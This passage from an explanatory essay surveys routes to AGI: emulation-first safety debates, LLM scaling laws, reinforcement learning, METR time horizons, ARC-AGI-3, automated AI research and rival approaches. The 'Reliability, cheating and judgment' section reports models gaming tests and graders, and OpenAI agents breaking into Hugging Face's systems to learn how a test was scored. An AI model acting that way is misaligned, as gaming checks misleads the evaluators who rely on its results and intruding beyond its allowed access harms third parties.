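Connell and Livingston objected to "silver bullets", their term for single missing mechanisms that would supposedly complete an otherwise adequate system. Their examples include richer forms of logic, deep understanding of language, a robot body and quantum physics. They argued that a mechanism that solves one problem may not solve another, so researchers have to be sure which problem they face.

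They put Hawkins in a different category, among researchers who organise a whole system around one core principle. They thought the danger there was more serious, because if the principle is wrong, everything built on it is wrong too. They did not recommend Goertzel's approach either. They classed integration as another form of "just add more", and used the humanoid robot Cog to illustrate how hard it is in practice for one project to have the best available technology in every area at once.

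Language models support the search for a single learning method more than they support Goertzel's design. The same basic training procedure produces a network that can translate, write programs and answer questions about history, without a separate module for each. But this procedure doesn't use Hutter's search through all programs or follow Hawkins's theory of the cortex, so both men were closer to right about the general kind of solution than about the specific method. Developers do add memories, search tools and other software to a finished model, so there is still some room for integrating separate components around a learned core.

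Modern language models also combine approaches that Connell and Livingston put in separate categories. The two placed neural networks under copying the brain, learning from rewards under adding more experience, and learning by reading under silver bullets. Their paper did suggest that insights from one path might be useful on another.

### Which order would be safer

People separately debated which approach ought to come first. Several wanted emulation to come first but did not expect it to. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The poll did not cover whether emulation would come first.

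The main reason for preferring emulation is that a copied person would start with human values. Someone designing an AI from scratch would have to specify values such as fairness in a form a machine can use, or find a reliable way for it to learn them. Eth adds that psychologists could examine an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and that the brain's messy structure would make it harder for an emulation to improve itself quickly. Emulations of careful, ethical people might then work on the harder problem of designing a safe AI, thinking much faster than biological researchers.

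Bostrom was less enthusiastic about emulation. According to Eth, he argued that designed AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity will have to survive its arrival in any case, and developing emulations first would add a second dangerous transition. Bostrom also considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three possibilities, because it would be messier than other designed systems and would not inherit a person's compassion. Work on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI by accident, so he thought it might be better to promote designed AI even if emulation would be safer once it existed.

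Eth disagreed because he thought the transition to designed AI would be less dangerous with emulations to manage it. To reduce the risk of getting neuromorphic AI instead, he wanted faster development of nanoscale probes, tiny devices that could record from inside a living brain. He expected these probes to help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. But he acknowledged a serious problem with relying on ethical emulations. If companies copied whichever workers were most profitable, competition might push them to neglect safety, and the emulations' original characters would offer less protection.

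The 2011 workshop's participants were more cautious about policy. Their tentative best guess was that people should not speed up emulation research, mainly because doing so would make superintelligent machines arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

The debate was still open twelve years later. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), chaired by Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, noted that past discussions had assumed emulation would take a long time and had not agreed on whether the neuroscience behind it would help AI capabilities more than safety. Many people had since come to expect AGI sooner, which left less time to act on any answer. At another workshop in 2024, Foresight Institute therefore asked whether a large effort on emulation or brain-computer interfaces could change the order in which the technologies arrived.

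## Large language models trained further by reinforcement learning

Developers first train a transformer to predict text, then train it further with rewards and run it inside software that lets it act. OpenAI's first GPT model had about 117 million weights and interested mainly specialists. Its successors lead the field in late 2026, along with similar models from Anthropic, Google and others. OpenAI credits its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

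### Predicting the next token

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. During pretraining, the network reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, the error that training tries to reduce, depends only on the probability p that it gave to the token that really follows:

loss = −ln(p)

Given the passage "The kettle boiled, so she made a cup of", the network might give "tea" a probability of 50 percent, "coffee" 35 percent, "soup" 5 percent and everything else 10 percent. If the next word is "tea", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is "soup", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

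The network produces these probabilities from a score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. When "tea" is correct, the slopes are −0.5 for "tea", 0.35 for "coffee" and 0.05 for "soup". The update moves each score against its slope, which makes "tea" more likely and lowers the score of "coffee" more than that of "soup". Backpropagation carries the correction to the earlier layers. The text supplies the correct token at every position, so a trillion tokens contain about a trillion training examples that nobody had to label.

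Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it into bits, so pretraining optimises the same quantity as Hutter's compression prize. As Hutter had argued, a network needs some knowledge and reasoning to predict text very well, for example when the next word is the result of a sum or the name of the culprit in a detective story.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation, and that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

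L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

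1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss came from the shortage of data. Hoffmann's group then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens):

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token, which comes to between 5 and 6 × 10²³ operations for both Gopher and Chinchilla. With about the same amount of computation, Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

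These formulas let a company estimate how good a large model's predictions will be before paying to train it. Goertzel had nothing comparable to offer his funders for cognitive synergy. But the returns diminish quickly. Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Halving both therefore takes about 90 times as much computation. The formulas also don't predict which skills a model will have at a given loss.

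### Rewards for answers that a program can check

A pretrained model simply continues text, and a likely continuation of one exam question is another exam question. Developers therefore train it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Since 2024 they have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI introduced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method the following January. A simple version works as follows:

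1. The model writes several separate attempts at a mathematics problem, say eight, each with pages of working.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25.
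4. Backpropagation makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Attempts in which the model checks its work or tries a second approach succeed more often, so training reinforces these habits without anyone having to demonstrate good reasoning. DeepSeek reported that an early version of its model, trained this way without worked examples, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students.

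If all eight attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. DeepMind's Atari system had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where it almost never reached a reward. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof by accident, but a pretrained one sometimes does, and reinforcement learning can then make correct proofs more likely. Reinforcement learning works much better after pretraining than on its own.

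An April 2026 study found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up, according to a summary in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of publications. The study attributed the change to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. This training is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

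### Tools and memory

A harness is the software that lets an LLM act and remember. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. A long job can produce more text than the model can read at once, so many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

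Such details can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July. The standard harness for the benchmark, a set of puzzle games, discarded the model's reasoning after each move. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction.

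Models can also extend a harness themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which Astra could write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote these programs for one game while playing it, whereas builders of cognitive architectures had designed similar planners and memories in advance.

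### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known evidence that these systems are becoming more general comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its 2025 paper, proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

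chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
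| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its statistics, which lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent but did not change the overall trend.

By spring the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR treated anything above that as unreliable on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

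METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

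Completing a week-long software task doesn't show that a model can do other kinds of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledges that all its original tasks came from programming and research. It tried to extend the method to areas such as self-driving, but with less robust data.

### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a very different kind of test. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It also has a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's own method of compacting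 context. The table combines the September results with those in ARC Prize's launch paper, as revised in April, and its July report on Claude Opus 5.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

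The first three rows are comparable and show a very large improvement in six months. The last row is a different measurement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that Sol had used the Standard harness.

ARC Prize also counted the moves each player needed, to measure how much experience it takes to learn a game. About 500 members of the public provided the human figures. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system, by contrast, needed at least 46 hours of play to learn one game. Each Astra run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game.

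FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6 percent on that set, solving all but one problem, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the set was corrected between them, but the correction can't explain most of the increase.

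The mathematics result is weaker evidence of generality than the result on the games. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, so these problems closely resemble those developers train their models on. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private, although developers can practise on a public set.

### A common scale

Any single test eventually becomes too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. Epoch uses the models' scores to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. It can then compare two models even if one is too weak for the newer tests and the other too strong for the older ones. In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 about 150 and Astra 167, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

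The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability. Fourteen points a year would then mean

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months

This is close to METR's recent figure for the 50% horizon. Some agreement is expected, because forecasters derived the rule from METR's results. The index does show that models are improving on many tests at once, most of which have answers that a program can check.

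### Reliability, cheating and judgment

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. The curve above fits these two points with b at about 0.6, which would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. That last figure is a rough extrapolation because few of the tasks are that short, but it explains why companies still check the work of systems with such long 50% horizons. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) unless someone notices the errors.

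Reliable horizons look even shorter in real work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that leaves a three- or fourfold gap, probably because real tasks are messier.

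Another reason for caution is that scores depend on the harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the Standard harness and 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is arguably unfair, because a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would do badly too. That is a good argument for counting memory as part of the system, but ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard conditions by deciding for itself what to write down.

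Some of the models' successes on tests come from cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of it. METR also removed or fixed tasks in its 2026 set, partly because some were easy to pass without doing the work. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

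Reinforcement learning makes this behaviour likely, since it strengthens whatever the checker accepts, including tricks its designers did not foresee. The problem persists in newer models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, but training on checkable rewards would produce this pattern.

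In November, METR tested models directly on work that is hard to check. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such uneven profiles "jagged", since the same model can match experts on one task and fail at another that most people find simple.

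ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It considers Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Astra also falls short of OpenAI's own definition, because a system that is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time in the company's offices does not yet outperform people at most paid work.

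### Automating AI research

Language models might lead to AGI even if they never become AGI themselves, by helping to find a technology that does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most AI research happens on computers and consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. Models already do some of this work and can complete longer and longer pieces of it.
3. Faster research produces better models, which can then do more of the research.
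4. If this loop is strong enough, it will eventually produce systems that can design their own successors without human help. Those successors need not be language models.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and how far it goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI speeds up research by 10 percent, and the resulting models add another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains level off at a total of 20 percent. If each round adds at least as much as the last, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips.

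OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher's agents used $2,400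 worth of computing a day at list prices. Staff would on average rather lose 30 percent of their team's computing power for three months than lose the agents.

These figures measure how much work the agents do, not how much faster the models improve. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14. That is only 17 percent faster, although agents now do about 11 times as many hours of work per researcher as before.

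Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR unusual access. From August to October, METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic staff and examined results from unreleased models.

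METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This supersedes the company's August statement. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

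If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.18 (1.9 − 0.72). AI would then have made Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, staff had put their own speed-up at 12 times. A person's speed-up can exceed that of the research as a whole because writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

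Even the lower number is open to doubt. The index mostly reflects tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous summary of the assessment, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Naam suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending could explain much of it. Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one jump and otherwise steady progress.

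Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

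Researchers also cannot tell from a single doubling how strong the feedback is. They would need to know whether the faster pace is itself producing further acceleration, and one year of data from one company is too little to show that.

The last step of the argument requires deciding which ideas are worth trying, the kind of judgment found lacking in METR's tests. OpenAI's researchers attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. But some who work on pretraining had developed parts of their designs with an agent, and one credited it with important suggestions. Another thought he was still better than the agent at recognising promising ideas, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

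## Rival approaches and the case against language models

Several prominent researchers doubt that language models will become AGI, however far companies scale them up. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in early 2025 that making them larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. The critics disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks language models do not understand the physical world. David Silver and Richard Sutton think the models depend too heavily on human knowledge. François Chollet and Gary Marcus want AI to use explicit programs or symbols. Others say the main problem is that the models stop learning once training ends.

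### LeCun's world models

LeCun often says that AI has less common sense than a cat. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* illustrates his view with a teenager, who can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because he already knows what happens when a car hits a wall. A program without that knowledge may need millions of miles of simulated driving.

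LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, this probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But models can recover from errors. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts in which a model detects its own mistakes, and the best models now reach correct answers after very long chains of reasoning. This objection is therefore much weaker than it was. The objection about physical common sense is harder to answer.

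LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess at details nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA predicts only a summary of the next image, a list of numbers that can leave such details out. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes its three parts. A state encoder E summarises an image x, an action encoder A summarises an action a, and a predictor P estimates the summary of the image that will follow. Training reduces

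loss = distance between P(E(xₜ), A(aₜ)) and E(xₜ₊₁)

The network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same summary, but the summaries would then be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving, calls this representation collapse. One remedy is to add a penalty when the summaries of different images vary too little. Another is to calculate the target with a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

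A robot can use the trained predictor to plan. *RoboJEPA* (2026) does it as follows:

1. The program encodes the camera's current view and a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf.
2. It generates many possible sequences of arm movements and predicts the summary that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates variations of them and repeats the comparison.
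4. The arm carries out the first movement of the best sequence, and the program plans again from the new view.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and by Meta's figures it succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates pixels. A task of 20 actions would still take more than five minutes to plan.

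Later work has enlarged the predictor to billions of weights, but *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls the planning results of earlier JEPA studies "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but found current models brittle. Long tasks are especially difficult. Someone planning a trip from New York to Paris thinks first about flights, not about the muscle movements needed to get out of a chair. LeCun therefore proposes a hierarchy of JEPAs that predict at different levels of detail and over different lengths of time, as summarised in *VJEPA* (2026). Researchers have only begun to build such planners.

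LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company "starts with fundamental research" and would not have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

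The 2026 results on ARC Prize's games make that hard to accept for digital environments. GPT-6 Astra built a small world model when one game required it, by writing a program to predict the guards' patrols. But the games are simple grids, and success at them is weak evidence that a language model could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Robotics remains the best argument for LeCun's approach. JEPA models have shown their abilities mainly in vision and control, so it is an open question whether learning to predict physical events could lead to skill in programming or mathematics.

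### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that could improve it, and that imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people know. A machine trained on the writings of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and more text from the same period would not have corrected it. People abandoned such explanations by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to test their ideas in the same way.

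Silver and Sutton have a similar objection to training on people's ratings. Someone who rates a cake recipe without baking it can reward only recipes that already seem good to them. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on whether people enjoyed eating the cake. They call this a grounded reward because it comes from the consequences of an action.

Their proposed agent would learn throughout one long stream of experience, perhaps over years. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. If it chose the wrong measurements, the user's later reports of satisfaction would be used to correct it. The agent would plan using a learned world model that predicts the effects of its actions, such as how the user's sleep would change if they joined a gym.

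Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, with feedback from a proof-checking program on which steps were valid. Silver's earlier work is another reason for optimism. AlphaGo learned first from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

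Most real-world problems lack the exact rules and clear winner of Go. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never got from closed problems to open-ended ones, but reply that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, from exam results to carbon dioxide levels. Many of these measurements arrive slowly, however. A health assistant that waits three months to see whether its advice worked gets 40 results from one user in ten years. With a million users it would get four million a year, still far fewer than AlphaProof's hundred million, and each would be much harder to interpret than a checked proof. An agent may also find ways to improve a measurement without doing what the user wanted, as language models sometimes do on tests.

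The training of language models has moved towards Silver and Sutton's position. Developers now train them extensively on problems whose answers a program can check, and Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's reasoning model as a sign that the new era may have begun. The results of 2026 support their view that experience would drive further progress. But reinforcement learning on mathematics works so well only after pretraining, so the results do not show that human text is the wrong place to start. AlphaProof itself started from a pretrained language model. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the same olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language.

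Silver wants to do without that start. He has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable one (Folha de Pernambuco, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*). He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product (Exame, 2026, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*). The company has since arranged to use Google's data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Investors evidently trust Silver's record, but that record comes from games and formal mathematics, where the rewards are unusually clear.

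### Program search and neuro-symbolic AI

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a model that has memorised solutions to a million problems may be very useful but not very intelligent. He thinks deep learning is good at intuition, meaning the quick recognition of familiar patterns, but poor at exact reasoning about something new. A short program can express an exact rule and apply it correctly to any input, so Chollet wants a machine to respond to a new problem by searching for a program that fits the few examples available, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop, his partner in ARC Prize, founded the company Ndea to build such a system.

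A language model can supply the suggestions. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle in the first ARC test. His software ran them and selected those that reproduced the worked examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than GPT-4o could by answering directly.

In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied a similar method to real research problems. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. This is probably the most impressive result of program search so far, and it depended on both a language model and an exact test of success.

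Chollet's criticism of plain language models was largely correct, because making them larger barely improved their scores on his first test. Reasoning models then did well on it without a separate component to search through programs. When OpenAI's o3 made the first big advance in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. If so, his idea of program search worked inside a language model, without anyone having to build the search by hand. Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 have further weakened the claim that such models cannot handle new problems. Chollet's concern about cost still holds, since Astra's runs are far more expensive than paying people to play.

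Marcus proposes a broader combination called neuro-symbolic AI, in which neural networks handle perception and language while symbolic software handles facts, logic and rules. DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaGeometry is a good example. A symbolic program derived everything it could from a geometry problem, and if that did not solve it, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

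The case for symbolic methods is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. A report by 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) distinguishes the "plausible" reasoning of language models from formal reasoning, whose conclusions must follow from the premises. Better test scores do not remove this distinction, because a model that is right 98 percent of the time may still get its next answer wrong.

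In 2025 Marcus argued that he had been vindicated by language models' reliance on tools such as a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic system. He has a point, since these tools make the models much more reliable at calculation. But an interpreter contributes no knowledge of the world, and the model writes the program and controls when it runs. This is a much smaller role for symbols than Lenat gave them in Cyc, or than Marcus had in mind in 2012.

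### Learning after training

A language model's weights usually stay the same while it is in use, so it can only consult notes from earlier work, whereas an employee gets better at a job by doing it. In 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and writing instructions for the next, which would fail however good the instructions were.

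Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. He left to found Core Automation because he thought such basic research was no longer possible at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sutton goes further and estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company the two men have founded. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep revising as its circumstances change.

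Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training, "totally curable", citing continual backpropagation, a method his group published in 2024. The group trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of photograph. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random weights. But the experiment measured how well networks learned each new task, not how well they remembered old ones, so while it is good evidence that networks can keep learning, it is much weaker evidence that Sutton can cure forgetting.

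Developers of language models can reply that a model does learn within a session. Astra learned ARC Prize's games without any change to its weights. Notes and summaries can carry some of this learning over to later sessions, but it is unclear whether they are enough for a job that takes months to learn. METR's tests do not show whether they are, because even the longest tasks are separate, self-contained assignments.

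Updating the weights during use would also create practical problems. A company would have to store a separate version of the model for each customer or combine what the model learned from all of them. Its safety tests would apply only to the version it tested, and the model would change from the first day of use.

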